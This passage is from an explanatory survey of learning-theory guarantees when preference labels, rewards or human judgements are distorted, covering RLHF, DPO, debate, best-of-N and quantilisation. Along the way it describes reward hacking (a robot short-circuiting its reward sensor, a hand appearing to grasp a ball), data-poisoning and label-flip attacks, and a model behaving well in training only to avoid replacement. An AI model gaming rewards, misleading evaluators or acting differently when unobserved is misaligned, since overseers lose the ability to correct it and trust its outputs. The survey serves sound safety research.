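Later results are mixed. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) extends the method to mathematical reasoning. Training a student to prefer a 7-billion-parameter model's answers over a 3-billion-parameter model's improved it about as much as using checked answers from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) examines the biases that can arise when all the pairs come from the same two models. Both it and the original work trained only models with at most 8 billion parameters, so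 neither tests the effect on larger ones.

Some preference pairs make the student worse. Geng and colleagues found that training a student to prefer answers from a 72-billion-parameter model over those from a 32- or 14-billion-parameter one lowered the student's score, possibly because training also made the rejected answers less likely, even though they were good. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) reports that pairs from a 7- and a 3-billion-parameter search model lowered an 8-billion-parameter student's score by 1.3 points on a test of multi-step questions.

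That paper also tested the assumption that the larger model gave the better answer, by comparing both answers in each pair with the correct one. In its other datasets, this showed which answer was better for only 18–24% of the pairs, mostly because both answers were wrong in the rest. Among the pairs it could test, the larger model was right on 85–89% of search questions but only about 66% of reasoning questions.

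## Which guarantees hold when the distorted signals are human judgements?

Suppose the hydrologist now wants a language model to write flood bulletins for the public. No gauge measures how good a bulletin is, so she shows people two bulletins at a time and asks which is better. She then fits a reward model, which gives every bulletin a score r, by assuming that people choose bulletin A over bulletin B with probability

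1/(1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. When two bulletins have equal scores, each wins half of their comparisons. A bulletin that leads by 1 point wins 73% of them, and one that leads by 2 points wins 88%. The hydrologist picks the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, which is the same as minimising log loss. She then trains the language model to write bulletins with high scores. Engineers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes the same assumption but doesn't train a separate reward model.

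Some mistaken choices do no harm. If one bulletin is 1 point better than another, people still pick the worse one 27% of the time, and the model infers from this frequency that the lead is only 1 point. Systematic mistakes, however, distort the scores. Suppose readers unconsciously add 2 points to any bulletin that sounds certain. A cautious bulletin that is really 1 point better than a confident one then wins only 27% of comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model fits these choices perfectly, with scores that put the confident bulletin ahead. More comparisons can't correct this, by the two-worlds argument, because people who really valued confidence that much would make the same choices.

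### An experiment on checking an AI's answers

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested how well people catch the mistakes of an AI system that usually knows more than they do. They gave 106 British freelancers 48 questions each, with two possible answers per question, on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an artificial language. For each question, participants first estimated how likely each answer was. They then saw GPT-4's answer, revised their estimates, spent about 20 minutes researching online without AI tools, and gave final estimates. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right, and it answered 75% of the questions correctly. Half the participants also received a list of research questions, written by GPT-4, to help them check its answer.

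The participants with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Someone who accepted every answer from GPT-4 would have scored 75%. On average, participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after researching it themselves, even when it was wrong, although their confidence grew less in those cases. Several said they had found nothing to contradict the answer and took this as a sign that it was correct. When GPT-4's answer was wrong, experts judged that only 39% of the research questions it suggested were likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer.

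A pilot study with 192 people found similar results. GPT-3.5 alone answered 75% of the questions correctly, while people who could chat with it answered 69% correctly. People who also saw arguments for both answers reached 73%.

An influential earlier study found that people and a chatbot together did better than either alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and suggest that part of the gain may come from people answering the questions they know and accepting the chatbot's answers to the rest. If someone knows 30% of the answers and the chatbot is right on 75% of the others, together they get 82.5% right. But this strategy catches none of the chatbot's mistakes on questions the person can't answer, and the gain disappears once the chatbot can correctly answer every question the person can.

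These experiments used laypeople, two-option questions and simple kinds of help, so experts or longer debates may do better. But they suggest that when people judge an AI's output, their mistakes tend to follow the AI's. Such errors fall on the same questions and in the same direction, and the guarantees for preference data differ mainly in what they assume about this pattern.

### Random errors and rare errors

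The easiest assumption is that every label flips independently with the same probability ρ. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, cite concerns that more than 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a popular collection of human preferences, are noisy. They prove a bound for a family of training methods that includes DPO, in a simplified setting where the language model's internal representations of the prompts form two clusters in d dimensions, one for each correct choice. If the clusters point in sufficiently different directions and training stops early enough, the share of new comparisons that the model ranks wrongly is at most of order

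exp(−dγ²/(5(2+γ))),

where γ measures how tight the clusters are. For d = 4,096, a typical size for Llama models, this is below one in a million at γ = 0.2, but 0.37 at γ = 0.05.

The flip rate does not appear in this bound, but it must stay below one half by a margin of order ((2+γ)/γ)·√(ln n/n), where n is the number of comparisons. At γ = 0.2, and ignoring constants, 10,000 comparisons are enough for a flip rate of 17%, and a million are enough for 46%. As with random label noise in ordinary classification, flips make the data less informative but do not change what the model eventually learns.

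If the hydrologist knows the flip rate, she can also correct the loss, as she could for flood labels. Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, show that with n comparisons, the corrected version of DPO then approaches the best policy at the rate 1/√n, whereas the earlier proof gave only n^(−1/4). Increasing the comparisons from 10,000 to a million reduces the first bound by a factor of 10 and the second by a factor of about 3.

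Another assumption is that errors can go in any direction but are rare. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method called R³M, which adds a separate offset to the lead in score for each comparison. The offset represents the annotator's bias on that comparison. The method penalises each offset by λ times its size, so it uses one only where the recorded choice looks implausible.

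With the best offset, no comparison can pull on the scores with a strength above λ, much as Huber's loss caps the pull of an outlier. At λ = 0.2, a choice that contradicts the scores by 3 points pulls with a strength of 0.2, compared with 0.95 without the offset. A choice that agrees with them by 2 points pulls with a strength of 0.12 with or without it.

Suppose people make n comparisons, s of which are biased, and there are k scores to learn. Bukharin and colleagues prove that if the scores and the bias on each comparison stay below fixed limits, the average squared error in the score differences over the compared pairs is of order (s + k)/n. If s grows like √n, s/n falls from 1% at 10,000 comparisons to 0.1% at a million, and the fitted score differences on those pairs converge to the true ones.

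However, the theorem sets the penalty so high that the best offset is always zero, because one unit of offset on a single comparison adds a penalty of 1/n but lowers the average loss by less than 1/n. The guarantee therefore applies equally to ordinary Bradley–Terry fitting, and the evidence for using offsets comes from experiments. R³M did better than standard training on three simulated robots with three kinds of artificial error, and its DPO version did better than DPO on dialogue and summarisation.

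Confirmation bias probably doesn't meet the condition. If readers misjudge a steady 5% of bulletins, the number of wrong labels, s, grows in proportion to the sample size, n, so s/n stays at 0.05.

### A constant share of wrong labels

Zhou and colleagues also consider an adversary who inspects the whole dataset and then changes up to a share ε of the labels. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features of an answer. Their bounds concern the shortfall, which is how much less true reward the trained model earns on average than a comparison policy. For RLHF with unlimited data, the shortfall is at most of order

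√(dκ)·√ε/γ,

where κ is large if the recorded comparisons say little about the kinds of answers the comparison policy gives, and γ is now the smallest curvature of the logistic loss over the permitted rewards.

The factor √ε is 0.22 at ε = 5%. An earlier method, from *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024), keeps only the 1−ε share of comparisons that fit best. Its bound under similar conditions contains ε^(1/4), which is 0.47 at the same ε, but it also holds when the adversary corrupts the features of the answers.

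If the comparisons vary in every direction, the shortfall improves to order ε/(γξ), where ξ is the average squared feature difference in the direction where that average is smallest. Zhou and colleagues conjecture that no method can improve on this dependence on ε.

The other factors can greatly increase the bound. If the feature differences have length at most 1, ξ can't exceed 1/d, so with ten features 1/ξ is at least 10. The factor 1/γ grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, because when one bulletin nearly always wins, a small change in its win rate corresponds to a large change in its lead. A bulletin that wins 99% of comparisons leads by 4.6 points, and one that wins 99.9% leads by 6.9. If no bulletin can lead another by more than 3 points, 1/γ is 22. With ten features and ε = 5%, the bound is then at least 11, ignoring constants, even though no shortfall can exceed 3. To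 guarantee a shortfall below 1 point, ε would have to be under 0.5%.

Some developers flip labels on purpose to protect the annotators' privacy. Zhou and colleagues show that if an adversary corrupts the labels after these flips, the bound on the lasting error grows by a factor of 1/(1−2ρ), where ρ is the flip rate, because the correction for the flips also magnifies the false labels. At a flip rate of 25%, the factor is 2. If the adversary acts before the flips, the correction does not magnify this error.

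Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, study an attacker who flips at most K of N preference labels. In a simplified version of DPO, a flip changes a comparison's gradient by a fixed amount that depends only on how different the two answers are. Whoever trains the model can therefore calculate the potential damage from each comparison before training, without knowing which labels are false. The paper's method, Trim-K, deletes the K comparisons with the largest potential damage. The remaining error in the gradient is proportional to K/N, and the error in the parameters is at most the gradient error divided by the curvature of the loss.

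Suppose there are 10,000 comparisons and K = 500. The 500 most dangerous have a potential damage of 1 each, and the others 0.2 each.

- Without a defence, the attacker can shift the average gradient by 500/10,000 = 0.05.
- With Trim-K, the surviving flips can shift it by only 500 × 0.2/9,500 = 0.011. But deleting the 500 comparisons can itself shift it by up to 0.06.

Trimming therefore helps only if the deleted comparisons mostly agree with the rest. The explicit worst-case bound for Trim-K is never lower than the bound for doing nothing. Yang and colleagues say their guarantees don't show which method is best. In their tests, trimming helped most when the attack concentrated on the high-impact comparisons.

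One can also limit the total size of the deviations instead of the share of wrong labels. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) does this for feedback from several sources. As the permitted total increases, its upper and lower bounds on regret grow at the same rate.

### When the model of the person is wrong

The hydrologist can also infer what people value from what they do. Suppose she watches an experienced dam operator open and close the gates, and wants to learn how he weighs flood damage against lost water. She needs a model of how his actions depend on his goals. In the usual model, he takes better actions more often, but real people are also short-sighted, overoptimistic or mistaken about how the gates work.

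Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove one discouraging result and one encouraging one. In the first, the operator's behaviour can be arbitrarily close to the assumed model in every situation, yet the squared error in the inferred reward exceeds half its largest possible value. The construction needs continuous actions, such as gate openings, and adds extremely narrow spikes of probability at exactly the openings in the record. These spikes hardly affect the operator's overall behaviour, but they determine which reward best explains the record. Hong and colleagues think such a coincidence is unlikely in practice.

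Their second result assumes that the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards, with curvature at least c, as the reward parameters change. The expected squared error in the parameters is then at most (2/c)·D, where D is the average KL divergence between the operator's real behaviour and the model. If D = 0.02, the typical error is at most 0.2 for c = 1 but 2 for c = 0.01. This is a continuity guarantee, because the limit on the error shrinks towards zero as the model of the operator improves. The assumption fails in some simple navigation problems, but in tests with simulated biases and with real people playing Lunar Lander, small errors in the model did not cause large errors in the reward.

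Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to measuring the error in an inferred reward by its distance from the true one. Multiplying a reward by 100 moves it far from the original without changing any decision, while a tiny reward and its negative are close together but rank policies in opposite orders. They therefore remove differences that don't affect the ranking and rescale what is left to a fixed length before measuring the distance. They conclude that, by this measure, very mild errors in the model of the person can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

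For example, suppose the operator prefers the wider of two openings either 50.1% or 49.9% of the time. His behaviour is almost the same in both cases, but the inferred rewards are opposites, and after rescaling they are as far apart as possible. Getting the ranking wrong does little harm if he has no clear preference because little is at stake, but it may do a lot if he was choosing carelessly. His choices alone aren't enough to tell which is true.

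*Human irrationality* (2021) found in simulations that wrongly assuming a biased person was merely noisy did far more harm than the bias did when the learner accounted for it. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward nearby because he can't see a larger one further away. A learner that doesn't account for his short-sightedness will infer that the distant reward isn't much better.

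Learning the bias and the reward together is often impossible, although it would solve this problem. Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that a preference for simple explanations is not enough to recover both from a single dataset. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) examines the same difficulty for biases such as confirmation bias in users of AI systems.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose modelling what the evaluator believes happened. In a well-known experiment, evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand meant to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the evaluators thought it had grasped the ball and gave a good rating. If the learner is given the evaluators' beliefs, it can attribute the rating to grasping instead of to the hand's actual position.

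In Lang and Forré's theory, each rating is a sum of the features that the evaluator believes are present, weighted by how much she values them. The learner can recover these values if her beliefs vary enough between observations. If she always believes that a bulletin is exactly as accurate as it is clear, the learner can recover only the sum of the two values. The learner also needs a description of her beliefs. Lang and Forré prove that a description richer than the true one is enough if it can express everything in the true one and her beliefs also vary enough when described in its terms. They suggest building it from the internal representations of large AI models but have not tested this.

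### Feedback from somewhere else

In 2017, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues proved an impossibility result for agents that learn from rewards, in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. If every true reward and every kind of corruption is possible, any agent's worst-case shortfall in true reward is at least half that of the worst agent. One of their examples is a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reward. The robot might bake cakes instead, but the reward for cakes could be the corrupt one.

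Limiting the number of corrupt states may not be enough. Everitt and colleagues construct cases with few corrupt states in which even an agent that treats the observed reward purely as evidence earns almost no true reward. This happens because the agent learns about each state only while it is in that state, so when a corrupt state shows a falsely high reward, no observation from another state can reveal the error.

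The proposed remedy is decoupled feedback, in which the agent can learn about one state while it is in another. For example, the robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful. Suppose there are two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one state is corrupt.

| Feedback | Observed in state 1 | Observed in state 2 | True rewards still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
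| Each state shows only its own reward | state 1 has 0 | state 2 has 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
| Each state shows both rewards | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

In the second row, any other pair of true rewards would mean that both states were corrupt. More generally, if at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn a state's true reward by observing it from more than 2q states, because most of those observations must be correct. Observing it from a single state is also enough if that state is certain not to be corrupt.

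The majority argument assumes that corruption is tied to a place rather than to a person's opinion. A short circuit in the shower does not change what people in the kitchen think about showers, but a reader who overrates confident bulletins does so wherever she is. Everitt and colleagues say that irrational behaviour and mistaken evaluations probably need different assumptions.

### A debate that tolerates wrong answers

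One assumption about human judgements is that people answer at most a share ε of questions wrongly, and that nobody knows which ones. A debate between AI systems can be designed under this assumption. In a debate, two systems argue for opposite sides of a question too large for a person to answer directly. They break it into smaller questions until the outcome depends on a few that a person can judge, so a systematic mistake on one of these can decide the debate.

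The remedy is to make one debater the adversary. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob argues that it is false. Bob may choose a rule that marks at most a share ε of all questions, and whenever a marked question comes up, he can replace the human answer with any answer. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when some argument for her statement survives every possible set of errors up to this size. The errors people actually make are one such set, so her argument survives them too.

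Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can overrule ten answers. If Alice's case depends on a single answer, Bob can overrule it and win. But if she has eleven arguments, each sufficient on its own and with no questions in common, at least one survives.

A rule that covers every possible question is too large to write down. Instead, one can save a copy of Bob before the debate and ask it about each question, resetting it every time so that its decisions stay consistent. Testing the copy on randomly chosen questions shows whether it marks too many. But the copy must already have worked out Bob's strategy, which could be very hard. Debaters with limited computing power may also protect only against sets of errors they can describe efficiently.

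The main gap concerns whether to count human errors over the distribution of questions people normally face or the distribution that reaches them in debates between well-trained systems. These distributions may be very different. Suppose people are wrong on 1% of ordinary questions, and the debates only lead to questions that make up 0.5% of the ordinary ones. People could then be wrong on every question they judge in the debates and still be wrong on only 1% of ordinary questions. Researchers can observe which questions come up in debates, but a low error rate on them remains an assumption.

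It is also unclear how anyone could measure ε for questions without a known correct answer. Sometimes a team of experts with plenty of time can give better answers, and comparing these with ordinary ones gives some indication of ε. Otherwise, one could raise ε until the system stops being useful and then lower it slightly. This provides no guarantee on its own, because the resulting value depends on how large ε can be before the system stops being useful, rather than on how often people are wrong.

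A more basic worry is that few conclusions may have such robust support. Suppose we replace the human with an oracle that can determine whether any given computer program eventually stops, and the debate is about one particular program. Only a tiny fraction of all questions about programs bear on that one, so Bob can overrule every relevant answer. Alice then wins only if she can prove her claim without the oracle. Many specific questions about a new AI system could have the same problem.

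Errors are easier to deal with when the learner knows where they occur. In *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, Gaikwad (2025) considers two possible worlds whose rewards differ only in a small set of situations where the feedback is biased. A learner that can recognise these situations can concentrate its questions on them. If they make up 1% of all situations, a learner that asks at random reaches one of them only once in a hundred questions on average.

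### Errors that reviewers share

Combining many judgements helps when the errors are independent. If eleven reviewers are each right 75% of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 97% of the time. If they all fail on the same 25% of questions, the majority is right only 75% of the time, however many reviewers there are.

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that correlated errors will be a serious problem when AI agents do safety research. Most or all of them are at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. They imagine ten papers by AI agents, each providing evidence that the next AI system is not secretly pursuing goals of its own. If each paper had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten were wrong would be one in ten billion. But if all ten depend on the same theory of how AI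 systems behave, and there is a 5% chance that the theory is false in a way that invalidates them, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 5%.

Bowkis and colleagues identify three sources of such dependence. The agents share weights and training data, the human reviewers share biases, and the papers share methods and assumptions. Training on human approval adds to the problem, because the errors that remain are mostly those that reviewers don't notice. Some dependencies are hard to find, because a group of papers can be dependent even when no two of them are correlated.

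Debate in its current form does not solve this. It breaks a claim into steps of a deductive argument, whereas a safety assessment has to combine uncertain findings whose errors may be related. Basing the assessment on a few key papers would make the dependencies easier to see, but it would require trusting the agent that selected the papers.

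## Does a low average loss still protect once the model is put to use?

Suppose the hydrologist has a sound guarantee that her model's clean loss is low. That loss is an average over the true distribution P, but she may meet cases in different proportions when she uses the model. The weather may change, or she may use the model to choose between options, and then the cases that matter are the ones it ranks highest.

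### How far use can raise the loss

Let U be the distribution of cases in use, and suppose that no event is more than C times as likely under U as under P. If ℓ(z) is the model's loss on case z and is never negative, then

L_U(f) = Σ U(z)·ℓ(z) ≤ Σ C·P(z)·ℓ(z) = C·L_P(f).

If no kind of day becomes more than twice as common in a wetter decade, the average loss at most doubles. It doubles exactly when the model errs only on days that become twice as common. If cases arise in use that never occur under P, no finite C exists and the bound gives no guarantee.

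A change in the weather may give a C of 2 or 3, but selection can make C far larger. Suppose the hydrologist's reward model overlooks a dangerous mistake in 0.1% of ordinary flood bulletins. She generates N candidates and publishes the one with the highest score (best-of-N). A bulletin can be published only if it is among the candidates, and the chance of that is at most N times its ordinary probability, so C is at most N.

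| Candidates | Bound on the chance of publishing a misjudged bulletin | Actual chance if misjudged bulletins always score highest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 2% | 2.0% |
| 100 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 100% (no guarantee) | 63% |

Training the language model on the scores can raise C even faster. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard idealisation, in which training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βs), where s is the answer's score and β is the strength of the optimisation, and then rescales. With scores between 0 and 1, C can approach e^β, which is 148 at β = 5 and about 22,000 at β = 10.

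Distorted training data weaken the guarantee before selection begins. Under 5% TV contamination, a model with an observed loss of zero may have a clean loss of 0.05, so choosing the best of 20 candidates is enough to remove the guarantee.

Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the trained model close to the original in KL divergence, but this limits C only weakly. Raising the share of dangerous bulletins from 0.1% to 10% is a hundredfold increase, yet the KL divergence from the original can be as low as 0.37. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) shows that staying close to the initial model does not by itself prevent this kind of failure when the preference data contain few examples of the bad answers.

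### From error to regret

When a model's scores guide the choice of a policy (here, a way of writing bulletins), the relevant measure is regret, the true reward of the best available policy minus that of the policy chosen. If every score is within e of the true reward, the policy with the highest average score has regret of at most 2e, however extensively the optimiser searches.

A small average error gives a similar guarantee only if, for some fixed C, no permitted policy writes any bulletin more than C times as often as the original model does. Let e now be the average error on the original model's bulletins.

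1. The best policy's true reward is at most its average score plus Ce, by the bound above.
2. The chosen policy's average score is at least as high as the best policy's.
3. The chosen policy's true reward is at least its average score minus Ce.

The regret is therefore at most 2Ce. With e = 0.002, this is 0.08 for C = 20 and 2 for C = 500.

Dandapanthula and colleagues give an example in which the average error is tiny but the regret is close to its maximum. In a version with bulletins, good ones have a true reward of 0 and dangerous ones −1. The reward model correctly scores good bulletins 0 but scores dangerous ones +1. The original model writes a dangerous bulletin only once in a thousand, so the average error is 0.001 × 2 = 0.002. A test on a few hundred ordinary bulletins would probably not reveal the error.

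| Strength of optimisation β | Share of dangerous bulletins after training |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.7% |
| 5 | 13% |
| 10 | 96% |

At β = 10 the regret is about 0.96. Training has made dangerous bulletins 957 times as common, and they are the only ones the reward model gets wrong. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) likewise concludes that accuracy on held-out comparisons is not enough, because optimisation moves the model towards answers that were rare or absent in the data. These are often repetitive or overlong answers that score well but people dislike.

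Labelling more examples helps surprisingly little if the examples come from the original model. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common kinds of dangerous bulletin, and an expert's label corrects the score of only the kind she has seen. In a million bulletins from the original model, she finds about 1,000 dangerous ones, but many are of the same kind, so they cover only 63% of the kinds. At β = 10, the kinds she missed make up about 89% of what the trained model writes. Dandapanthula and colleagues instead draw the examples for labelling from a distribution that gives extra weight to whatever optimisation might favour. About 20,000 labels then cover every kind with 95% confidence.

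The contrast is so sharp partly because the reward model in the example can't generalise. If it could learn from one dangerous bulletin to recognise similar ones, it would need fewer labels under either scheme. The general theory also assumes that the true reward lies within a known distance of the reward model's scores. Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge that one typically can't verify this. Still, in their experiments on clinical notes and on flattery, relabelling in this way reduced the exploitation of scoring errors, while relabelling ordinary outputs did not.

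### How many candidates are too many

With best-of-N, more candidates make it likelier that a good one is among them, but also that a badly overrated one is. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a bound with one term for each effect. With rewards between 0 and 1, the regret is at most of order

K·ln(1/e)/N + e·√N,

where e is now the root-mean-square error of the scores on the original model's answers. K measures how rare the good answers are. If the policy for comparison gives only answers from the best 5% of the original model's output, in their original proportions, K is 20.

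Ignoring constants, the bound for K = 20 and e = 0.01 is about 1.0 at N = 100 candidates, 0.4 at 1,000 and 1.0 again at 10,000. Regret cannot exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing at 100 or 10,000 candidates. Huang and colleagues construct cases where the regret itself, not only the bound, increases like e·√N, up to logarithmic factors. On a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-N first rose with N and then fell.

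The usual statistics can hide this decline. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) points out that the highest-scoring of n candidates beats a fresh answer from the original model with probability n/(n+1), which is 99.9% for n = 999. But a win here means a higher score from the reward model, so the win rate keeps rising with n while the true reward may be falling.

No method can do well if the scores are poor where the good answers are. Huang and colleagues prove that, for K of at least 16, the regret of any method can be as high as e·√K/4, which is 0.011 in the example. They also give a method that comes within a constant factor of this limit. It picks answers at random, with probability proportional to how far each score exceeds a cutoff, instead of taking the highest-scoring answer. This caps C, so drawing more candidates can't push the regret above a fixed bound. But the hydrologist needs some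 idea of both K and e to choose the best cap.

### Quantilisation

An older way to cap C is quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor proposed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), illustrates the problem with a system that is told to make money on the stock market and does so even if it causes a crash. A quantiliser starts from a base distribution of ordinary options, such as the things people normally do, and picks at random from the top-scoring fraction q instead of taking the option with the highest score.

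*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) states that a quantiliser picks no option more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution does. So C = 1/q. The hydrologist could generate 1,000 bulletins and publish one at random from the 50 with the highest scores. Each candidate then has at most a 1 in 50 chance of publication, so C is at most 1,000/50 = 20. If the reward model misjudges 0.1% of bulletins, she publishes a misjudged one at most 2% of the time. Publishing the highest-scoring of the 1,000 had no such guarantee.

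The best of 20 candidates has the same cap but a lower average score. On average it lies at the 95.2nd percentile of the scores, while a random pick from the top 5% lies at the 97.5th. Carey restates Taylor's theorem that, if scores can only overrate options, no other strategy has a better guarantee than a quantiliser. If the score overrates the base distribution's options by k on average, the quantiliser's true reward is at least its average score minus k/q.

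Suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and k = 0.002.

| Fraction q | Average score | Guaranteed true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 6% | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| 1% | 0.995 | 0.80 |
| 0.2% | 0.999 | none |

Whether k is small depends on the base distribution. The post *when to use quantilization* defends the assumption that it is small by arguing that a teacher may forget to penalise some failures, but should not forget the mistakes she often makes herself. If ordinary behaviour leads to disaster in one in a thousand cases, a quantiliser with q = 1% may cause disaster in one in ten.

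Quantilisation can also lose its advantage when scores underrate some options, because the low-scoring options it discards might be the valuable ones. Carey shows that if the score can be wrong by any amount in both directions, only imitating the base distribution has a guarantee. In his experiments, quantilisers beat full optimisation on all three simulated tasks with misleading scores, but they clearly beat plain imitation on only one, and it was not the task to which the theorem applied. The programs had to learn the top fraction from a limited number of demonstrations, so they only approximated a true quantiliser.

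The cap also applies to one choice at a time. If a plan has ten steps and the system draws each from the top 10%, some sequences can become 10¹⁰ times as likely as before. To keep C at 10, the hydrologist would have to rank and sample whole plans.

#### Corrupt rewards

Everitt and colleagues prove a version of the guarantee for agents that learn from rewards. They assume that at most a share ε of the states are corrupt, that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that the agent can reach any state and stay there. They also assume that high rewards are common enough that, for every δ, at most a share δ of the states have a true reward below δ. The agent visits every state, then stays in a random one whose observed reward is at least δ.

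1. At least a share 1−δ of the states qualify.
2. At worst, all the corrupt states are among them and are worth nothing. They make up at most ε/(1−δ) of the qualifying states.
3. The average true reward is therefore at least δ(1 − ε/(1−δ)).

The best threshold is δ = 1−√ε, which limits the regret per step to 1 − (1−√ε)². At ε = 0.1%, the threshold is 0.968, so at most 3.2% of the qualifying states are corrupt and the regret is at most about 0.06. Under the same assumptions, an agent that maximises the observed reward can have a regret close to 1, because it will choose even a single corrupt state if that state has the highest observed reward.

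In a small grid world with one corrupt tile and four good ones, a standard reward-maximising agent had an average observed reward of 0.92 but a true reward of 0.01. A quantiliser with δ = 0.8 had nearly the same observed reward and a true reward of 0.77. With a single good tile, the quantiliser's true reward was 0.05, because few states other than the corrupt one offered a high reward. Results varied widely between runs, because an agent that settled on the corrupt tile stayed there.

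Other kinds of randomness don't necessarily help. If 99 of 100 actions lead to the corrupt state, an agent that occasionally acts at random will keep ending up there. The quantiliser draws states at random, not actions, so the number of actions leading to a state doesn't affect how likely it is to be chosen. Everitt and colleagues give a more general quantiliser for environments where an agent can't stay in one rewarding state. Its guarantee is often weak, and they describe it as unsuitable for practical use.

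### Which cases fail

A success rate of 99.9% doesn't specify which cases fail. For daily flood warnings, it allows about one failure every three years. If dangerous floods are equally rare, the model could miss every one of them. A guarantee that the model approximately matches the river's behavior doesn't help if the error is averaged over the same days.

The 2025 research agenda of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) raises this problem for its own approach. The institute aims to prove that a training process with enough resources produces honest AI systems, but learning theory usually guarantees only a success rate of 1−ε, where ε here is the share of failures. Standard theory treats these failures as randomly distributed, but in the worst case for safety, an advanced model can choose strategically where to fail.

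Paul Christiano, in *Handling adversarial errors*, argues that we can say little about when a learner's errors will occur, so a safe system should withstand a small number of them at the worst possible moments. In his example, one error is enough to ruin the result. Someone asks an AI system whether the number of primes between 1 and 8,000 is even or odd. To check the answer, the trainer asks the same question about each half of the range and rewards the system if the three answers are consistent. The trainer then repeats this with one of the halves, chosen at random, until a single number is left, which a person can check.

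Suppose the system wrongly classifies 1 as prime but classifies every other number correctly. Its final answer is then wrong, although it misjudges only one number in 8,000. Its answers are consistent with each other at every step, and the random path reaches the number 1 only once in 8,000 attempts, so the trainer will reward the wrong answer thousands of times, on average, before finding the mistake.

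Here the error does great harm by bad luck, but there are also reasons to expect errors where they do harm. Optimisation searches for the options with the highest scores, which include those the reward model overrates most. Debates could likewise lead to the questions that people get wrong.

A model might also do well in training only because good performance there keeps it from being replaced, and behave differently once that pressure is gone. Christiano calls this scenario outlandish and isn't sure anything like it could happen. Even then, a system that tolerates a few errors at any time would be safe, as long as the learner notices and corrects its errors.

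Someone may also plant errors deliberately. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents needed to affect a language model stayed nearly constant as models grew from 600 million to 13 billion parameters and their training data grew with them. A guarantee that assumes a fixed fraction of corrupted data can therefore make a model seem safer than it is. If the dataset becomes twenty times larger, the same documents make up a twentieth of their former share but remain about as effective. A limit on the attacker's documents would have to be an absolute number, or a fraction that shrinks as the dataset grows. A low average loss does not rule out the damage either. If a model's behaviour changes on one input in a million and losses lie between 0 and 1, its average loss rises by at most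 0.000001.

Average performance does depend on the corrupted fraction. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted various shares ε of the text used to train language models. They found that perplexity on clean text, a measure of average loss, rose roughly in proportion to a power of ε. They also prove that for smooth problems the power is normally 2, because the loss is flat at its minimum and a small shift in the parameters barely raises it. Reducing ε tenfold then reduces the increase in loss a hundredfold.

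The measured exponent was not a whole number, and it changed with model size and training time. Halder and colleagues can explain such exponents in a simplified regression problem where rare, extreme examples carry much of the information. For one distribution whose tails fall off like the third power, the exponent is 0.6 if the number of parameters grows in proportion to the data and 1.33 if data are ample. A tenfold reduction in corruption then reduces the damage by a factor of only 4 in the first case and 21 in the second. They present the link to real language models as a hypothesis.

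### When an average is enough

A worst-case guarantee, such as "the loss is at most τ on every input", holds for every distribution of use, however large C is, but it is much harder to obtain. Testing can't establish it without covering every input, because a run of tests without a failure shows only that failures are rare. For the forecasts, it would also require the river to be predictable every day, which it may not be.

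One compromise is to require a worst-case guarantee only for the behavior that matters most. The post *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* adopts Christiano's standard that a model should always behave acceptably and, on average, achieve a high reward. The hydrologist might accept clumsy bulletins as long as none tells people to stay in a house that is about to flood. This property is narrower than accuracy, so it may be easier to verify, but she still has to define it and show that it holds for every input.

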